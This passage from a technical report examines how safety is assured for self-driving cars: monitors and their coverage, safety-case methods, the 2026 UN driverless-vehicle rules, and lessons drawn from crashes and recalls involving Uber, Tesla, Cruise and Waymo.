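The last condition can easily fail. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the requirements for both channels overlooked loads that fall off lorries. If they did, the backup is certainly imperfect and the network fails once in 10,000 miles. If they didn't, the backup is perfect and the network fails once in 100,000 miles. The averages of p_A and p_B are still about 1/100,000 and 1/1,000, but the average of their product is 1/10,000,000, ten times the product of their averages.

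A monitor that has to perceive the road may not qualify as possibly perfect. Littlewood and Rushby's argument suits a reactor shutdown system that compares a temperature with a limit, but a lidar monitor has to find every object the car could hit. Engineers already know of objects it might miss, such as a dark tyre lying flat on wet asphalt. Once they know of one it does miss, p_B is 1, and the bound is just the network's failure rate.

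One could reserve the word "perfect" for the monitor's logic, meaning that it always reacts correctly if its measurements are right. Let p_L be the probability that the logic is imperfect. Both channels then fail with a probability of at most

p_A × p_L + P(A fails and B's measurements are wrong)

Engineers could make the first term very small with a short program and a formal proof. The second term has the same problem as before, because heavy spray may hide an obstacle from the camera and the lidar at once. If the lidar is wrong in 1 of every 20 cases where the network fails, the second term is 1 in 2 million miles, which is 50 times the bound in the example, however good the logic is.

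A channel that needs no perception, such as a limit on how sharply the car may steer at a given speed, is much more plausibly perfect, but it averts only the few failures that involve impossible or violent commands. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple, verified subsystem could justify a confident starting belief for conservative Bayesian inference. This suggestion is weakened by the same trade-off, since the subsystems that engineers can verify most easily tend to prevent the fewest crashes.

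### Better driver, weaker monitor

If the monitor cannot be perfect, engineers can try to measure how well it works. The crash rate of the whole car is

crash rate = rate of dangerous situations × (1 − monitor coverage)

where the network causes the dangerous situations and monitor coverage is the share that the monitor averts. Measuring the two factors separately takes far less driving than measuring the crash rate. It also seems to solve the problem of updates, because after retraining the network a team would only have to measure the first factor again.

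In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) call this solution illusory. As the network learns, it may stop causing the situations that the monitor handles well but keep causing those that the monitor handles badly. They wanted to know whether this happens in practice and whether it can make the whole car less safe.

They used an end-to-end network that drove at up to 50 km/h through a town in the CARLA simulator. It learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its weights to earn more reward. They saved the network at five stages of training and called the saved versions controllers C1 to C5. All five had the same monitor, which used a lidar that the network did not have. The monitor's conventional code tracked objects, estimated their speed and braked if the car came too close to one.

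Each controller drove the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. The default level had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the others doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both. Each controller first drove without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. Terrosi and colleagues then replayed the recorded run with the monitor on and let it brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. Without the replay, an early false alarm could have slowed the car so that it never reached the danger.

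The table gives crashes per kilometre. The averages over the four traffic levels for C1, C3 and C4 are calculated from the published rates.

| Controller | Without monitor, default traffic | Monitor coverage, default traffic | With monitor, default traffic | With monitor, average of four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.228 | 0.256 |
| C2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.120 | 0.154 |
| C3 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.205 | 0.217 |
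| C4 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.151 | 0.206 |
| C5 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.125 | 0.174 |

C5 was by far the best driver. Without a monitor, it caused 42 per cent fewer crashes than C2 in default traffic. But monitor coverage fell from 0.76 to 0.57, and with the monitor on, C5 crashed slightly more often than C2. The same happened at every traffic level. The gap was widest with twice as many vehicles, where C5 had 26 per cent fewer crashes than C2 without the monitor but 18 per cent more with it.

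A team that had measured coverage with C2 and assumed it still held for C5 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre on average, 39 per cent below the measured rate of 0.174. The prediction would also have made C5 look like a clear improvement, although the car with C2 was the safest of the five.

Falling coverage alone does not make a car less safe. Suppose that in 1,000 kilometres a network causes 80 dangers from vehicles ahead, of which the monitor averts 95 per cent, and 20 from pedestrians at the side, of which it averts 10 per cent. Coverage is then 78 per cent, and the car has 22 crashes. If training reduces the dangers from vehicles ahead to 20 and leaves the others unchanged, coverage drops to about 53 per cent, but the car has only 19 crashes. The car becomes less safe only if training adds dangers that the monitor fails to avert. For example, if training reduces the dangers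 from vehicles ahead to 10 but increases those from pedestrians to 30, total dangers fall from 100 to 40, but crashes rise from 22 to 27.5.

Something like the last case must have happened between C2 and C5. Averaged over the traffic levels, the monitor averted 0.45 crashes per kilometre in C2 and 0.24 in C5, while the crashes it did not avert rose from 0.15 to 0.17. From C4 to C5, by contrast, the car became safer even though coverage fell sharply.

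Terrosi and colleagues give no margins of error. A run can end in at most one crash, so each controller had at most 600 crashes per traffic level. With so few crashes, chance could easily shift the comparison between C2 and C5 by 10 per cent in default traffic, where the measured increase was only 4 per cent. The average increase over all four levels was 13 per cent. Chance could shift that average by about 5 per cent if most runs ended in a crash, so the increase is probably real. The fall in coverage is much too large to be due to chance.

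Terrosi and colleagues stress that their numbers do not carry over to real cars. Without the monitor, their best controller still crashed about once every three and a half kilometres, and a mature network improves more slowly and makes different mistakes. They present the result as proof that the effect exists and make no claim about how common it is. The experiment also left out crashes that the monitor itself might cause. The monitor raised a false alarm in 0.4 to 1 per cent of time steps, or 144 to 360 times an hour at ten steps a second. A network that learned bold but safe manoeuvres might trigger more false alarms, and a vehicle behind could run into the car when it brakes.

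They conclude that a team has to assess the network and the monitor together after every change to the network. This is much more work than testing them separately, although replaying recorded dangers in simulation would reduce it. They also ask whether developers make matters worse by using the monitor's alarms to train the network. Such training would teach the network to avoid exactly the dangers that the monitor can already avert.

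### Putting the evidence into one argument

Engineers must keep track of which version of the network each result depends on and what each result assumes. They do this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated domain. The argument starts with a claim about the whole car and breaks it down into smaller claims until a test report, a proof or a record from the road can support each one. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a common way of drawing such arguments, shows the claims and evidence in a branching diagram.

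An early attempt to do this for driving networks was nn-dependability-kit, an open-source toolbox that Chih-Hong Cheng, Chung-Hao Huang and Georg Nührenberg presented in 2018. It used GSN to organise the argument and supplied tools to produce evidence for its branches. One tool measured how many combinations of driving conditions the data covered, another tried to prove that the network's output stayed within limits, and a third monitored whether the network's neurons responded to a new image as they had to the training data. The developers report that Audi used a proprietary version to improve a Level 3 component for motorways. The toolbox brought prevention, proof, testing and monitoring into one argument, but each tool produced a separate result, and GSN has no rule for determining how much two results overlap.

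*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) points out other weaknesses of GSN. GSN shows how people structure an argument but offers little help in judging whether the evidence is good enough, and teams sometimes draw the diagram to document decisions they have already made.

Chen and colleagues build on Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed to make such arguments stricter. It allows only five kinds of step between claims, called blocks. It also adds side claims, which state why a step is justified, and defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false. The team has to refute each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. An invented stop-sign case shows the five blocks at work:

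| Block | Step in the argument | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion (makes a claim specific) | "Safe at junctions" becomes "drives past at most a stated number of stop signs per million miles" | The number ignores how busy the junctions are |
| Substitution (swaps in an equivalent claim) | A claim about the road becomes a claim about a test set with the same mix of conditions | The mix dates from before the fleet moved to a rainier city |
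| Decomposition (splits a claim) | The car passes a sign only if the network misses it and the monitor does not react | The car can also detect the sign too late to stop |
| Calculation | Miss rate × (1 − monitor coverage) | The team measured coverage with an earlier network |
| Evidence incorporation | A test report supports the miss rate | Labellers overlooked some of the signs |

The defeater in the fourth row is the effect that Terrosi and colleagues found. A diagram without defeaters could contain the same calculation, with good evidence for both numbers, and nobody would have to ask whether the two numbers can validly be combined.

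A safety case can also show where one strategy makes another more useful. Suppose tests support a claim of one failure per million miles in familiar conditions, and the car meets unfamiliar conditions once every 10,000 miles. A cautious assessor with no evidence about the unfamiliar conditions assumes that the car fails every time it meets them, so the tests support a claim of only about one failure per 10,000 miles. If a monitor recognises 84 per cent of unfamiliar situations, as the best monitor of Keser and colleagues did for real obstacles, and stops the car safely, the supported rate improves about sixfold, to one failure per 59,000 miles. The situations the monitor misses still account for nearly all of the remaining risk.

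Assurance 2.0 aims for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible new information would overturn the verdict. Confidence in a car on public roads will hardly ever reach this standard, because the car can always meet a situation that nobody considered. Small doubts also add up. If a case rests on 20 claims and the team is 99 per cent sure of each, it can be only 80 per cent sure that all of them hold. Chen and colleagues list measuring confidence, handling leftover doubts, confirmation bias and a lack of automation among the method's unsolved problems.

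Chen and colleagues' own contribution is a template for finding the claims. It divides development into three phases (requirements, verification and validation, and the time after deployment) and applies six headings from factory quality control to each: people, machines, methods, materials, measurements and environment. They apply it to an end-to-end driving system, and one of them works at Wayve, which builds such systems. The template should help teams notice a missing topic. But Chen and colleagues describe the result as a complete set of safety arguments, which is too strong a claim for a checklist, because a team can fill in the environment heading for every phase and still not think of flooded roads.

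*Assessing a Safety Case*, a Waymo publication (Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues, 2025), proposes rating how well the evidence supports each claim, starting with the lowest-level claims. This is another way to show reviewers where the evidence is weakest. The ratings are still judgements, and every claim could score highly even if two of them shared a mistaken assumption.

Once the fleet is driving, its records can support or undermine a claim in the safety case. Suppose the safety case assumes a monitor coverage of 95 per cent, but the monitor fails to avert 5 of the first 20 dangerous situations. If the claim were true, five or more misses would occur in only about one in 400 fleets, so the team should withdraw the claim and every conclusion that depends on it. Crashes alone would take much longer to reveal the problem, which is why regulators are also interested in near misses. The European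 Commission tested two warning signs on 1,402 crashes involving human drivers and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations. Distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.88, and time to collision did so with an AUROC of 0.83. The test does not establish whether these signs also predict the crashes of automated vehicles, which make different mistakes.

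### What the UN rules ask for

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The safety case is central to these rules. According to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks.

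One of the rules' two legal forms, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. It falls under a 1958 agreement by which these countries recognise one another's approvals. The regulation is not yet in force. The agreement's parties have six months from 30 July 2026 to object, and it takes effect after that unless more than a fifth of them do (United Nations, 2026). UN News had earlier reported an expected wait of about a month in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

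Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, but it has no direct effect on manufacturers. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start the process of adopting all or part of it into national law, and that a country that decides it cannot do so gives the forum its reasons in writing.

Both require a safety case for the automated driving system and a safety management system, which is how the manufacturer organises safety work from design to retirement. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the January draft required the safety case to consist of claims, arguments and supporting evidence. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the global regulation as requiring evidence from simulation, test tracks and real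 roads. According to UN News, manufacturers must also fit a data recorder, report on performance after deployment and show that their simulators are credible.

Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes Regulation 185's paragraphs on testing. The safety case must explain how the manufacturer chose scenarios "to provide reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries", and state the method, metrics and targets. Assessors check whether the combined results from simulation, track and road are enough to support the claims. To count as robust, a safety case needs tests that reasonably cover foreseeable conditions, including some outside the ODD. The manufacturer can measure coverage by the scenarios it tested and by the driving skills the vehicle showed in them.

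Under the regulation, the manufacturer thus chooses the metric and the target and defends them to the assessor. This makes sense for a technology that changes quickly, and it avoids writing a poor measure such as neuron coverage into law. However, two manufacturers can both comply while presenting very different amounts of evidence. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring scenario coverage, writes that miles driven are not evidence under the regulation. That claim is stronger than the paragraphs it quotes, which list real-world testing as one of the three sources.

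Looking at all the test results together helps answer the question that Littlewood and his co-authors asked, because an assessor can see whether the road tests cover what the simulator left out. But test coverage is different from monitor coverage, and none of the paragraphs that Foretellix quotes requires a manufacturer to measure the monitor again after retraining the network.

In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed an "AI management system", described on GlobalAutoRegs, that would regulate AI through the company's processes for data, training, testing and change control. One stated advantage is that authorities would not have to re-approve a model after every update. That would save much work, and a careful company could still repeat its own tests. But given the experiment of Terrosi and colleagues, those processes would need to test the network and monitor together for each update,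 because a network that drives better on its own could otherwise pass every check and make the car less safe.

Other gaps have come up in the same series of meetings. The United Kingdom listed requirements that the regulation gives no specific way to assess. Japan proposed examining whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, partly because the cause of an accident is difficult to find afterwards. A safety case for an end-to-end system also has fewer places to attach evidence such as a measured miss rate for perception. A guidance document covering the structure of the safety case was on the forum's agenda in November, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

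The value of a safety case also depends on who reviews it. In comments to NHTSA, Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, supported the draft's safety case and reporting duties but warned that without independent review the safety case could become "a documentation exercise". American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly steps in after a defect appears, so manufacturers would judge the safety cases for cars they want to sell. Consumer Reports asked for the agency or outside experts to assess them.

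It also asked manufacturers to report the miles driven, whether the car had left its ODD, and whether it had started a manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition. An outside reviewer would need these figures to check a failure rate claimed in the safety case, since a rate can't be calculated from a crash count without the miles driven. NHTSA has since begun to update its guidance on automated driving, which may include a chapter on the safety case, but the guidance is voluntary and the agency is taking comments until the end of July 2027.

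## What do failures on public roads show about these defences?

Crash investigations and recall filings show how the defences worked together in practice, whereas a safety case sets out how they should. The same four questions apply to each failure: had the developers included the situation in the specification and the data, could a proof have covered it, had testers encountered it, and did a monitor or fallback act? Public records often don't establish which component was at fault, and an outsider can then only infer the answer.

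### A pedestrian away from the crossing

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator sat at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in its 2019 report.

Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away at 71 km/h and could have stopped in less than 30 metres. The software changed its classification of her several times, between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. Each change deleted the record of her earlier positions, and with it the evidence that she was walking into the car's path. The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then began a one-second pause, which Uber had added so that false alarms would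 not cause violent braking. The car hit her at 63 km/h. Full braking without the pause would have reduced that to under 30 km/h, ignoring the delay in the brakes.

The NTSB found that the design made no allowance for people who cross away from a marked crossing. Testers who based their scenarios on the design would probably have missed this case too. An attempted proof might have exposed the problem, because ordinary code, rather than a trained network, deleted the object's earlier positions. Engineers could have tried to prove that the car brakes for any object moving steadily into its lane, however the network classifies it, and the attempt would have failed. But they would have had to think of that property before the crash, and it is easier to see in hindsight.

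Two other safeguards could still have braked the car. One was Volvo's built-in emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever its own computer was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variants of the crash, and its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The other safeguard was the operator, who was looking at a phone until about a second before the impact. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

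### When the fallback is a person

Five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla Model X in Mountain View, California, steered out of its lane into the wedge of road between the motorway and an exit. It hit a barrier at 71 miles per hour, killing the driver. The car was using Autopilot, a Level 2 system, which steers and controls the speed while a person supervises. In its 2020 report, the NTSB found that the probable cause was that Autopilot steered the car out of its lane because of the system's limitations, and the driver did not respond because of a phone game and too much trust in Autopilot.

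Motorway exits are common, so Tesla's data presumably included many of them. The car's emergency braking did not react because its developers had not designed it to detect that kind of barrier. The only remaining defence was the driver, who had about six seconds to intervene after the car began to steer the wrong way.

A human supervisor mainly changes the answer to the question about monitors and fallbacks. A person can recognise a closed road or a police officer's signal, which a simple Checker cannot. But people watch less closely when the system rarely goes wrong, so improving the network can make the person a worse monitor, much as in the experiment of Terrosi and colleagues. Supervision also hides faults from anyone who counts only crashes. The Mountain View car had steered towards the same barrier before, and the driver had corrected it.

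A driver who supervises the system therefore needs monitoring too. Tesla's software estimated attention from the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel, which the NTSB considered a poor measure. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot's controls might not prevent drivers from misusing it. Four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked, partly because some updated cars later crashed.

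### A fallback that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging the woman underneath it for about six metres at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

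Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the car's data. Exponent found that the software had wrongly registered an impact on the side of the car. The car was programmed to respond to a side impact by leaving the traffic lane, a common minimal risk manoeuvre. A side camera showed the woman's legs the whole time, but the software did not track them.

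The fallback acted here and caused much of the harm. A proof that covered only the rule, showing that the car always pulls over after a side impact, would not have stopped the car from dragging the woman, because the rule's input, the location of the impact, was wrong. A rule that the car stays where it is after any contact with a person would at least not depend on that location. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to make them stay put after such collisions.

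Road testing was unlikely to find the problem. Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 to 100 million miles. By the rule of three, ruling out even the higher rate, one crash per 10 million miles, would take 30 million miles without such a crash. Cruise's driverless cars had driven about 5 million. A test with a dummy under the car would have been quick, but someone would have had to think of it first.

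### Construction zones in June, closed lanes in November

American manufacturers have to report safety defects to NHTSA and fix them, a process called a recall even if the cars never visit a workshop. Waymo owns its taxis and supplies most fixes as software. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, estimates that 100 per cent of the vehicles have the defect, since every copy of the software has the same fault.

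Recalls show only the faults that somebody found. The number of recalls depends on how far a fleet drives and how closely people examine its logs, so it does not measure overall safety. Waymo's low crash rates are compatible with all the recalls in the table. The table's details come from the filing on construction zones and, for flooding, from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) and NHTSA's (2026) reply to it. The details for November come from Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

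| Recall in 2026 | Vehicles | Events described | Defect | Restriction meanwhile | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads, May | 3,791 | 1 | On faster roads, the car may slow but not stop for a flooded lane it has detected | Tighter weather limits, updated maps | In development when Waymo filed |
| Construction zones, June | 3,871 | 13 | The car gives too much priority to avoiding other hazards, fails to recognise the zone, or both | Limits on freeway driving from 19 May, lifted from 25 June | In all vehicles by 29 June |
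| Closed freeway lanes, November | 4,488 | 11 | The car may enter a closed lane and keep driving | No freeway driving | In development in late November |
| Manual traffic control, November | 4,488 | 1 collision | The car may not follow an officer's signals correctly | None reported | In all vehicles by 6 November |

Press reports differ on the size of the November recalls. The June figure was 3,871, which covered fifth-generation vehicles that could drive on freeways without a person. Rivers gives 4,488 for November, when the recalls also covered the sixth generation. The Machine Record, a register of AI incidents, mentions a November report with the figure 3,871, which its writers probably carried over from June.

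The first entries happened in Phoenix, where one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs for closed ramps into construction zones that road authorities had planned in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to make the cars more aware of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June it decided to issue a recall. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone.

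The filing's "and/or" covers two different faults. A car that fails to recognise a closure has a fault in perception or in interpreting the scene, whereas one that gives too much priority to another hazard may have detected every cone correctly but planned badly. A passenger in one of the Bay Area cars said that the trouble began near a merge (*The Washington Times*, 2026). This offers some support for the second explanation, but a passenger cannot know which component was at fault.

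Eight more entries followed the remedy, between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo then updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, and that three cars drove into a lane closed with cones a few days later. The recall filing dates these three entries to 9 November. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes the state regulator on three entries on US Route 101 on 5 November. These may be separate events, or one of the dates may be wrong.

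By then, construction zones were in Waymo's specification, since the company had recalled its fleet over them. Its testers had presumably replayed the 13 earlier entries. The cars still entered other closures, so the repair may not have extended far enough beyond the known cases. Without knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the June update reduced the rate of entry.

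A proof could have covered only part of the problem. Engineers can specify that the planned path must never cross the line between two neighbouring cones, and could try to prove this for a planner that receives the cones' positions. But closures in general involve signs, cones and parked lorries, and are as hard to define in a formula as pedestrians. A monitor that checks for collisions might not help either, because a closed lane may be empty for hundreds of metres. Tsai and Hariri's driving-safety checks missed restricted zones in the same way.

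The entries also came in groups. Of the 24 in the two freeway recalls, 15 happened on three days: five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. Cars with the same software are likely to repeat a mistake at the same cones, whereas human drivers, who sometimes follow one another into a closed lane, can each notice the mistake. A few weeks without an entry are therefore weak evidence that a repair worked.

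Claims Journal reports Waymo's account that the closed-lane entries happened in unusual circumstances and caused no collisions or injuries. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports the same outcome for the 13 earlier entries. But by the rule of three, 24 entries without a collision are consistent with a collision rate as high as about one in eight, and the grouping of the entries further weakens the evidence. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, so it cannot show how dangerous these entries were.

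### Stopped correctly, then drove on

The recall over manual traffic control followed a collision in which the car obeyed an officer until something temporarily hid the officer from view. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. The car presumably moved because it no longer detected the signal, whereas a human driver would have assumed the officer was still there.

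Waymo's cars made a similar mistake with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a bus with flashing red lights and then set off before the lights went out. This is a guess, but a rule about making way may have overridden the rule about waiting, since the filing also mentions features that keep the cars out of the way of priority vehicles. NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's update worked. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update.

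The Cruise taxi also stopped first and moved off too soon. In all these cases, the car would have passed a scenario test that ended when it stopped. Testers need to keep the scenario running, hide the officer behind a lorry or leave the bus standing for another minute, and check what makes the car start again.

Hogan argues in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that such cases are hard because driving is social as well as rule-based. The main example is a traffic break, in which a police car with flashing lights weaves slowly across all lanes to hold back the vehicles behind it. In November a Waymo taxi tried to get past one and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Human drivers who have never seen a traffic break still tend to stay behind the police car.

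Hogan is right that no list of rules will contain every such situation. But this one required little social insight, since a rule never to overtake a police car weaving with its lights on would have been enough. A harder problem may be that each new rule can conflict with existing ones, as avoiding other hazards seems to have conflicted with staying out of closed lanes. Hogan expects developers to solve these situations one by one as they come up, but the repeated entries into closed lanes and the school-bus inquiry suggest that one fix per situation is often not enough.

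Transport Topics (2026) reports that on 20 April an empty Waymo taxi in San Antonio drove into floodwater at reduced speed. According to the recall filing, the cars could detect a lane that might be impassable and still not stop for it, so the detection worked at least in part but the response was wrong. A proof looks more practical here than for any other Waymo recall, because engineers could specify that the car must stop before any lane the software has marked as impassable. They would still have to choose how deep the water must be for the software to mark a lane this way, and too low a threshold would make cars stop for puddles on fast roads.

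### Taking the dangerous roads out of the domain

Until it had a remedy, Waymo's main defence was to narrow the operational design domain. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) made this compulsory on 11 November, when it barred the cars from freeways by restricting Waymo's permits for taxi service and driverless testing. The department called the driverless freeway trips an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide. It had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas, as Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

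California had gone further with Cruise, suspending its driverless permits three weeks after the 2023 crash. Cruise's cars could have dragged someone on any street, so the state had no particular kind of road to exclude.

A restriction works at once, and engineers don't need to know which component is at fault. But the car, or the people who plan its routes, must be able to recognise the excluded condition without relying on the faulty component. A map is enough to keep cars off freeways, but a ban on construction zones doesn't meet this requirement, because recognising the zones was part of the problem. Waymo could have used the authorities' schedules to keep cars out of the Phoenix zones, since those closures were planned, but schedules don't cover lanes that police close after a crash. The flooding restriction partly met the requirement, as it relied on weather information and on knowing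 which fast roads might flood.

Some faults cannot practically be avoided by restricting where or when the vehicles drive. An officer can direct traffic at any junction, and school buses stop on ordinary streets, so a restriction would have to cover most of the city or many hours of the day. These faults have to be remedied in the software.

Restrictions can also move the danger elsewhere. A taxi barred from freeways takes ordinary streets, where it meets more pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo has a good record on such streets, so keeping its cars off freeways is probably worthwhile until they stop driving into construction zones.

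The hardest decision is when to lift a restriction. In June, Waymo began returning to freeways nine days after it had started to install the new software, and the next recorded entries into closures came 14 weeks later. California's ban stays in force until Waymo has corrected the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Counting closures would test that better than counting clean freeway miles, because most miles contain no closure. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 closures, Waymo would need about 3,000 in a row without an entry. These would have to be different closures, since 20 cars that pass the same cones with the same software provide little more evidence than one.
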